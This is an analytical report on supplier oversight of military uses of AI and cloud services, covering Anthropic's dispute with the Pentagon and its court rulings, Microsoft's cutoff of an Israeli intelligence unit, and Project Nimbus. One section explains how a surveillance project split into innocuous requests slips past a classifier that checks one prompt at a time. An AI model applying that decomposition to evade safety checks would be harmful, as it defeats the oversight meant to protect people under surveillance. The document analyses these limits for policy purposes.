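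Outsiders can check very little of this, because neither company's full contract is public. Either company could probably say, without revealing any operation, who holds the logs, how many cleared reviewers it has and whether it has ever blocked a request. These details would be more useful than another statement of principle.

### The query about Venezuela

A supplier that cannot see prompts has to learn about military uses from other people. In January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid as well as in preparation for it, but Axios could not confirm what the model did. Albergotti says Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, although he thinks it played no meaningful role in the capture.

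Soon afterwards, by the Pentagon's account, someone at Anthropic asked Palantir about the raid. Descriptions of that exchange differ:

- A senior administration official said that an Anthropic executive had asked a Palantir executive whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official thought the question implied disapproval because "people were shot", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).
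- In the Wall Street Journal's version, which Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* relays, an employee asked a counterpart how Claude was used, not whether it was.
- Albergotti reported that the subject came up in a regular check-in between the two companies. The Palantir executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved, became alarmed and told the Pentagon.
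- Anthropic called that account false. It said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters".

A Pentagon spokesman told Fortune (2026) in February that the Pentagon was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Hegseth then raised the matter with Amodei in person on February 24. Amodei denied that Anthropic had expressed concerns to Palantir or brought up the topic beyond standard operating conversations.

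The court record resolves only part of the dispute. Michael declared that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor questioning a use of Claude, apparently in the same exchange. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use. Neither side disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it took action against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to the use.

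Most likely, someone at Anthropic did mention the raid in a routine call, and the Palantir executive heard criticism, whether or not the speaker intended it. Anthropic's denial doesn't rule this out, because it excludes technical discussions. Either way, nobody claims that Anthropic learned about the use from its own systems.

A supplier in this position can do little besides ask its partner, but asking hurt Anthropic. Michael cited its leadership's questions about a military use as one reason the company had become a greater risk. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask. The partner also has little reason to look for breaches on the supplier's behalf. Albergotti notes that Palantir sells to the Pentagon and, on principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its technology.

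Sometimes a supplier learns of a planned use because the customer asks for permission. In 2025 Anthropic refused requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies, who wanted to use its tools for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Suppliers can't rely on such requests to detect a customer that has decided to ignore the terms.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, a missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. Preliminary Pentagon investigations reportedly concluded that the United States was at fault. According to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, they found that outdated targeting data may have led the missile to the school, which was on the same block as buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy. American officials reportedly considered AI an unlikely cause, but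 the journalist Karen Hao cautioned on the radio programme Science Friday that "we don't know".

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike on a school in Iran (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", but said that this kind of use would not have violated the company's policies because a human makes the final decision.

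Amodei was probably right about the rule, since a ban on autonomous warfare does not cover targets that an officer approves. But he could not know whether an officer had really made the decision in this case, or whether Claude was involved.

The Pentagon struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war using a platform that runs Claude, Stan reports. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. Reviewers did not necessarily rush the approvals, because planners may have chosen many of the targets weeks earlier and several teams can work at once. But the pace shows why the quality of the human review matters, and a supplier with no access to the system cannot judge it.

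Full compliance with the company's terms would not have prevented this kind of mistake either, because a person can make a grave error by approving a target from an outdated list without breaking any of those terms.

### Why one prompt reveals little

If Anthropic had been able to read the prompts, it could at least have learned whether the military was using Claude to find targets in Iran. Finding a prohibited surveillance programme would be harder. Suppose a Pentagon office wants a list of the people who organise protests outside American military bases. Over several weeks, different employees give a model four jobs:

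1. Remove the duplicates from a table of names and addresses.
2. Write a program that matches two tables by phone number and date.
3. Sort a batch of public posts by topic.
4. Rank the rows of a table by a score based on three columns.

A supply office could make any of these requests, and none of them mentions surveillance, so there would be no good reason for a classifier that examines one request at a time to block any of them. If it blocked all matching of personal records, it would also block the office that checks soldiers' pay.

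The model may also do only a small part of the work. Once it has written the matching program, the office can run that program every night on millions of records without sending the model another prompt. Albergotti was told that language models usually make up about 10% to 20% of a customised application at Palantir. The model's developer may be unable to see the rest, even if it can read everything the model receives.

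The wording of a ban affects how much a supplier would need to see. A supplier cannot tell from a single prompt whether surveillance is "mass", the test in Anthropic's terms, and can seldom tell whether someone is "intentionally" watching Americans, the test in OpenAI's. To enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, a supplier would need to know what happens between the model's answer and the weapon, because a request to identify tanks in a photograph looks the same whether an officer or software reads the reply.

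A supplier could detect misuse better by linking requests from many users over several months. That would require long-term records of who asked for what, which an intelligence agency would be very reluctant to share with a private company. Someone inside the programme might recognise misuse more easily because they would know the programme's purpose. But a former Pentagon official asked in The Intercept whether even a one-star general could report a misuse of OpenAI's systems without the defense secretary reassigning them.

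### Why the military refuses vendor oversight

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for a military to keep its prompts from an AI supplier. If Anthropic had been able to read the military's prompts in January, some of its employees might have learned about the Venezuela raid before it began. Every additional reader could leak the plan or be recruited by a foreign spy. Security clearances reduce this risk, but militaries still limit each secret to the people who need it for their work, which usually excludes a vendor's compliance officer.

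Officials also worry about delay. In December 2025 Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that, according to people familiar with the administration, Amodei told the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack. A spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of Anthropic's proposed contract language had allowed missile defence. Commanders in such an attack would have only "minutes and seconds" to decide (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so a phone call would be unworkable. A written exception made in advance, which Anthropic says it offered, would make the call unnecessary.

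The same concern applies to less dramatic operations. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Axios reported that another official argued that the boundaries of Anthropic's two restrictions were unclear, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate individual cases or have Claude unexpectedly block a task. Military planners also feared that they might come to rely on a product and discover during an operation that its terms forbade the use. Albergotti compares this with Elon Musk's reported decision to cut off Starlink service during a Ukrainian operation because he feared escalation.

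Some also object in principle to vendors judging individual uses. According to Axios, Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company object to individual uses. A vendor with partial information is in a poor position to second-guess a commander. Albergotti adds that the maker of a fighter jet may warn that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain G-force, but does not ask the military to guarantee that no pilot will exceed it. The comparison works fairly well for a restriction based on reliability, since the pilot shares the risk, but less well for surveillance, where the risk falls on people outside the military who may never learn they were watched.

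These are strong reasons not to let a supplier approve or interrupt operations. They are weaker reasons to rule out a later review, which could not delay an operation or switch anything off. The secrecy problem would remain if the supplier's own staff reviewed the logs, but an inspector general or a congressional committee could do so under the existing rules for classified information. The supplier would then depend on the government to report its own breaches. Such a reviewer could have started with Claude Gov's risk scores, although a system that scores prompts could still miss the four requests about the protesters.

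## Cutting off a military customer

A supplier that finds a breach can stop providing the service. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some storage and AI tools after journalists reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit had apparently moved the calls elsewhere weeks before the cutoff. Google and Amazon also sell cloud services to the Israeli state, including its military, under a contract called Project Nimbus, but its terms seem to give them no right to do what Microsoft did.

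### The archive on Azure

Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence unit comparable to the American NSA. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate, customised area of Azure, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, which is based on a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

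The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it had classed as suspects. With Azure, it began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank, and sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the archive to plan lethal air strikes in Gaza. Several sources also insisted that the archive had saved Israeli lives by helping to prevent attacks.

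In July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. Some of this data belonged to other units, since dozens of them bought cloud services from Microsoft. The Guardian later put the archive of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes, or about 140 million hours at the same rate, in a report the Irish Examiner carried as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

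Microsoft told the reporters that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said they acted within international law, and later denied that Microsoft had worked with them on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to believe, because Microsoft had already said publicly that it sold Azure services to the defence ministry.

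### Two reviews of the same customer

Microsoft had made that statement in May 2025, when it announced the results of an earlier review. The statement appears to have been the company's first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war, and Fortune noted that it came nearly three months after an Associated Press investigation. Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

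Microsoft added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other suppliers' clouds. Neither limit explains why the review missed the archive, which was on Microsoft's own servers in Europe.

On August 15, nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. The investigators examined Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open anything the ministry had stored, because Microsoft promises its customers that it will not read their content in this kind of investigation.

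On September 25 the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) mentions records of the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Such records can show how much a customer stored, where it was stored, and which tools the customer used, but not whose voices are on the recordings. Microsoft therefore relied on the journalists' sources to learn what the archive was for. Smith acknowledged this when he thanked the Guardian, whose sources "had information we could not access".

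The second review used the same general kind of evidence as the first, so Microsoft may well have had the relevant records in May. The results probably differed in part because the Guardian had told Microsoft what to look for. Microsoft described the August allegations as "additional and precise".

Another possible reason is that some staff kept quiet. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior people at Microsoft feared some employees in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Staff could have formed a suspicion without reading the files. An intelligence source told +972 that the unit's requests made the purpose fairly clear, since it had said it was running out of space and that the files were audio.

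Microsoft's public findings are more cautious than the press coverage suggests. Sources told the Guardian that the company had informed Israeli officials of a violation by Unit 8200, but in his memo Smith neither names the unit nor says outright that it broke the terms. Microsoft later said it had given the ministry a chance to show that its use was permitted, but did not disclose the ministry's answer. Evidence from billing records and credible witnesses seems good enough for a company deciding whether to continue a service, though a court deciding a damages claim would probably want more.

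### What Microsoft switched off

Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, it kept supplying the ministry with software, professional services, other Azure services and AI tools such as translation. It also continued to help defend Israel against cyberattacks.

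Microsoft's terms ban mass surveillance of civilians but allow military customers, so a breach by one unit gave the company no obvious reason to stop an army hospital from using email. Hossam Nasr, a former employee who campaigned against the contracts, called the partial cutoff "a significant and unprecedented win" but also far too limited, SC Media reported. His criticism has some force even if one accepts the narrow ban, because Microsoft still doesn't read what the ministry stores, and another unit could start a similar archive under a subscription that remains active.

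Unit 8200 had probably moved the calls by the time Microsoft acted. Sources told the Guardian that the unit moved them out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first report, and planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the IDF responded to the Guardian's questions. Microsoft's summary mentions the planned move to a competitor but cites only public reporting, so it does not confirm that Amazon received the data.

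Fifty days passed between the Guardian's report and Smith's announcement. Microsoft might have kept the archive from being moved by freezing the account on the first day, but it would have been acting against a military at war on allegations it had not checked. If the unit's officers are right that the archive helps prevent attacks, a mistaken freeze could have led to deaths. Microsoft took a reasonable amount of time to investigate, but this also gave the unit time to move the archive.

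The loss still caused the unit some difficulty. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that the unit had lost large-scale processing and AI analysis as well as storage. Moving to another supplier would take time and technical work, and the unit might analyse intelligence less efficiently for a while. Analysts thought the change was unlikely to paralyse its intelligence gathering, and an Israeli official also played down the effect.

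Microsoft's cutoff has since become an issue in a criminal case in the United States. Prosecutors accuse Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a man from Gaza, of taking part in the attacks of October 7, 2023. Their evidence includes six recorded phone conversations that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, gave to the FBI. According to The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* (October 2026), a Shin Bet representative said in a case document that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies. No ruling had been reported by mid-October.

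The Shin Bet's statement conflicts with an Israeli security official's account that the military had spent weeks preparing for the cut-off, and with reports that the military had made extra backups. Perhaps Unit 8200 saved most of its archive but not these recordings. It is unclear why a cut-off aimed at a unit of the defence ministry affected the Shin Bet, though Unit 8200 may have stored the recordings for it. If the statement is accurate, the cut-off was more effective but less precise than the early reports suggested, and it may have weakened a prosecution unrelated to mass surveillance.

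### Microsoft's changes in 2026

Microsoft closed the inquiry on June 4, 2026 and said its findings had not changed. It promised a better review of national security work before it signs contracts, periodic reviews of how its policies apply as projects and conflicts change, and clearer guidance for staff. Employees can now report suspected misuse through a dedicated channel, anonymously if they wish.

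Microsoft will also re-examine how it manages security clearances in some countries. This could matter more than the other changes, because an employee with a clearance from a foreign government may know what a customer is doing while that country's law forbids them to tell head office. Microsoft has said it will keep following such laws, so even if it clarifies the rules for its staff, some employees may still be unable to report what they know.

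In May Microsoft announced that the head of its Israeli business would leave. Davies and Abraham reported that local media had linked the departure to violations of the company's ethics code and said several other managers had also left. The five-page summary of the inquiry mentions none of this. On May 7 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish the inquiry's findings, but the company has released only the summary.

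Shareholders have shown less interest, and in December 2025 they rejected a proposal for Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks work (The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026)). On December 7, 2026, a coalition of legal groups sent a second warning about Microsoft's remaining contracts, which it believes are probably contributing to violations of international law (Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026)).

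### The terms of Project Nimbus

Israel chose Google and Amazon in 2021 to provide cloud services to its ministries, public authorities and military. Microsoft bid and lost, according to Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender*. The Government Procurement Administration's *Nimbus Tender* lists the defence ministry and the IDF among the partners in running the project.

The full terms of Google's Project Nimbus contract with Israel are secret, but journalists have found or obtained several documents about them. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes a December 2020 email in which a Google lawyer warned executives that, if the company won, it would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". The lawyer wrote that Israel could change the contract unilaterally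 and that Google would have "almost no ability" to sue for damages if the government broke rules on permitted use. The article also quotes a 63-page contract overview from Israel's public procurement website. Under the terms in that overview, only Israel's adjusted version of the suppliers' service agreements applies, and the government "may make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue. A separate document on third-party software sold through Nimbus rules out any restriction, "including 'permitted use' rules".

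Google's managers understood these limits before they bid. In an internal report from January 2021, they expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the service, and noted that Google could not restrict what the defence ministry or the Shin Bet moved onto it. They wrote that a customer could use the services for any purpose that did not violate the law that applied to that customer. This is close to the "any lawful use" term that the Pentagon now demands, except that the standard is Israeli law. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes this report and a second one, written after Google had won, in which Google noted that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away".

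After the award, reporters asked a lawyer from the Israeli finance ministry whether the companies could ever end the service. "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no," he replied.

Google's public account is different. A spokesperson said in 2024 that the ministries using Nimbus agree to follow Google's terms of service and Acceptable Use Policy. The public terms forbid uses that can cause death or serious injury, or that violate other people's legal rights. Google also says Nimbus is not directed at sensitive, classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence. When The Intercept asked about the adjusted terms, Google answered that it had been "very clear" about the contract and that nothing had changed. Amazon has said little. EFF wrote to both companies about their human rights promises, but neither gave a substantive reply and Amazon did not acknowledge the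 inquiry (EFF).

Google's statement about its usage policy could be literally true but mean little in practice. The second internal report suggests that Israel agreed to follow the Acceptable Use Policy. But Google's staff saw a "relatively low risk" of a breach, because they thought the policy was mainly about harmful content such as computer viruses, which a government was unlikely to post. They also expected Israel's requirements to prevail wherever they conflicted with Google's terms. On this evidence, the policy still applies but would seldom stop a military use. Only the confidential terms could settle the question, and the Israeli finance ministry has refused to release them.

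Israel had good reasons to want such terms. Nimbus serves the whole government, so a supplier that could suspend it over a dispute about the army might also shut down a civilian ministry. In 2022 the justice ministry also warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders to restrict services to Israel. But the published terms cover the military as well as civilian ministries. Israel could have protected civilian services while accepting some limits on surveillance, and the documents contain no sign that it offered to.

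### Why only one supplier could act

| | Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Google and Amazon under Nimbus |
|---|---|---|
| Governing terms | Microsoft's standard terms | Terms adjusted by Israel |
| Ban on mass surveillance | Yes | Not known; any use in the catalogue allowed |
| Who discovered the use | Journalists, from insiders and leaked documents | No public finding of a breach |
| Right to suspend | Microsoft used it | None, according to a finance ministry lawyer |
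| Main location of the data | The Netherlands | Sites in Israel |

The contract terms made the most difference to how easily Microsoft could disable the defence ministry's subscriptions. Microsoft called the arrangement "a standard commercial relationship", so the ministry had accepted the same usage policy as any other customer, and Microsoft disabled the subscriptions without going to court. An American agency buying through the General Services Administration (GSA) would have been better protected, because GSA's clause generally requires a supplier to keep working while it pursues a claim.

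Even if reporters found a similar archive on a Nimbus server, Google and Amazon might have no contractual right to respond. Google might also find it harder than Microsoft to learn about such an archive from its own staff, because the contract required a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would receive government information they could not share with the rest of the company.

No supplier appears to have tested the Nimbus terms by trying to suspend a service. Google could perhaps disable an account in breach of the contract, but an Israeli court would hear the dispute under Israeli law, and the company would risk a lot of money. It had estimated that its Israeli cloud centre could earn $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to private companies. Microsoft's decision also put revenue at risk, since it had expected hundreds of millions of dollars over five years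 from its work with Unit 8200.

The reported move to Amazon suggests how a military may respond to this kind of sanction. If Unit 8200 transferred the calls and Nimbus covers them, Israel replaced a supplier that could cut it off with one that probably can't. Neither condition is certain. The Israeli army had used Amazon's cloud before, and Google's internal reports refer to a separate contract for classified work. Even so, other governments that watched Microsoft's decision now have a reason to ask for terms like Nimbus's before they sign cloud contracts.

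A military could also do without foreign cloud services. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had argued earlier in September 2025 that Israel needed to become self-sufficient in security industries, and Israel Hayom said the cut-off strengthened his case. One source told +972 that buying servers would have cost the unit much less than using Azure. Others said the archive was too large for the military to store by itself. If they are right, a refusal by all the large cloud companies, though not by Microsoft alone, might have forced the unit to record far fewer people, at least until it built more storage.

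According to Israel Hayom, Microsoft was the first American technology corporation to cut off services to the IDF since the war in Gaza began. Other known cases are only loosely comparable. Elon Musk's reported Starlink cut-off in Ukraine was not a penalty for breaking the terms of service. Anthropic refused surveillance requests from law enforcement contractors in advance, so it had no service to withdraw.

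Two years earlier, in the weeks after October 7, 2023, Microsoft had given the Israeli government limited emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and denying others. That help went beyond its commercial contracts, so the company could judge each request before doing the work, without having to show that anyone had broken its terms.

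## What a government can do when a supplier refuses

After Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, the unit apparently moved its archive to another supplier. The Pentagon could also have switched suppliers in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop its last two use restrictions. Nobody disputes a government's right to do that, but the Trump administration also tried to shut Anthropic out of all federal work and much private work. A court in California has ruled most of those measures unlawful. An appeals court in Washington has upheld one of them, an order that keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

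| Government response | What happened in 2026 | Legal position in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying, or end the contract | Open to the Pentagon throughout | Both sides agreed that it was lawful |
| Compel supply under the Defense Production Act | Hegseth threatened it on February 24 | Never tried |
| Order every agency to stop using Claude | Trump did so on February 27 | The California court found unlawful retaliation |
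| Bar military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Hegseth did so on February 27 | The government conceded that no statute allowed it |
| Exclude Claude under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Hegseth did so on March 3 | The California court rejected it |
| Exclude Claude under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Hegseth did so on March 3 | The appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

### The ultimatum

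Until early 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare applied throughout. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign in the Pentagon's records that it had a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the final break.

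In the autumn the Pentagon demanded access to Claude "for all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4 to March 4. Amodei presented the two restrictions as a judgment about what Claude could do reliably, not about how the Pentagon should fight. But the company also said that dropping them would contradict its founding purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

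The emails stayed polite while the public argument became sharper. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts. Newspapers quoted him as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

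The two men met on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He said that unless Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on February 27, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency.

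Hegseth also mentioned the alternative of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of their other work. It is unclear whether the law reaches as far as Hegseth suggested, because making a steel mill fill an army order first is different from making a software company give up its terms of sale. Compulsion would have required little of Anthropic for the version of Claude already on Pentagon computers, because only the contract limited what the military did with it. For a new version, the company's engineers would have had to train a model for uses they opposed, and people working unwillingly under a court order are unlikely to do careful work.

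The two threats don't fit together well. If the Pentagon had really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its systems, it would have had good reason not to force the company to keep supplying them. The threats make more sense as bargaining tactics, each making it harder for Anthropic to refuse.

### The orders of February 27 and March 3

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but said the company could not "in good conscience" give the access Hegseth wanted.

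At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that barred a maker of army boots from using Claude to run its payroll. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it had heard nothing directly from the Pentagon or the White House about where the negotiations stood.

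Agencies began to comply within hours. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgage companies and has no military role, announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

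Michael, who was still negotiating with Amodei, later wrote the formal justification, a four-page risk memorandum dated March 2. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

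The letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected. But Hegseth did not withdraw the post, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with the company. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model.

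Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government responded by citing news reports that the company was growing. Those reports were published after a judge had suspended most of the measures, so they are weak evidence of what a lasting blacklisting would have cost.

### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth based his March 3 decisions on two statutes. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it worried that global supply chains had left the Pentagon's computer systems open to attack. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. The secretary may exclude a supplier from contracts for such systems, but only after determining in writing that the exclusion is necessary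 and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered.

The second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers risks from "any person", not only an adversary, including the risk that they might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The two courts disagreed about Anthropic's designation partly because of these differences in wording.

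On March 9, Anthropic filed a petition in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and a separate lawsuit in San Francisco, which went to Judge Rita Lin. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that the company had to file both because the D.C. Circuit has exclusive power to review the designation challenged in the petition, but generally cannot be the first court to hear other federal claims.

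The first two rulings differed, as PBS reported in April. On March 26 Judge Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

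### The California ruling

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in her final decision on August 27. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI vendor and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, but she objected to everything it had done beyond that.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic first had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without them. Much of the evidence came from officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons a business negotiation had become a security threat.

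Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Judge Lin didn't believe this, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone raising a security concern, and Hegseth threatened the designation only after newspapers had reported the dispute. She also asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and he would not give a yes or no answer.

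The two quiet years are weaker evidence than she suggests. The Pentagon did not demand "all lawful uses" until autumn 2025, so the earlier period shows that it once tolerated the restrictions but doesn't show how it would have reacted if a supplier had privately refused the new term. The timing and language of the February posts are much better evidence. A department that only wanted to protect its computers had no need to publicly call a supplier's principles un-American, or to forbid contractors that make boots from using that supplier's software.

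She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting without first giving the company a chance to respond to the factual case. A response might have resolved Michael's fear of interference with a deployed model, a claim the government later dropped.

The designation also failed under section 3252 itself. She read the law as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. The Pentagon had skipped required steps as well. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without discussing any less intrusive measure, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the regulations assign it to the under secretary for intelligence. Government lawyers called the procedural errors harmless.

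Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and won nothing against agencies that had not acted on the order. The government had appealed Judge Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has appealed the August ruling. The government normally has 60 days after a civil judgment to appeal, though some motions filed after the judgment extend the deadline.

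### The Washington ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk in the continued use of Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The fullest public summary of their reasoning is *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, a small AI news site.

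The judges argued that the word "manipulate" can cover training. Anthropic trains each version of Claude, which shapes what the model will and won't do. If a future version refused a task the Pentagon wanted done, Anthropic would have denied the Pentagon that function by shaping the product, which in ordinary English is a way of manipulating it. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

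Anthropic replied that it had no back door or "kill switch". This did not persuade the majority, which was concerned about the next version rather than the installed one. The Pentagon could decline to install the next version, but it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The majority also rejected the argument about less intrusive measures. Because Claude was built into the products of many prime contractors, the judges accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to examining each use. They also held that any error in giving notice was harmless, because the Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19 and the company responded before Hegseth rejected its arguments on June 3.

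They agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. They wrote that the Pentagon had acted on "the company's refusal to assent to a contract term". The ultimatum of February 24 supports this finding, since Hegseth tied the designation to that term and offered a way to avoid being designated.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that a word takes part of its meaning from the words around it. Because "manipulate" appears in the statute beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she read it as a deceptive act intended to subvert a system. She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did meet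 the statutory definition, but this appears to be a mistake, because that was the majority's position.

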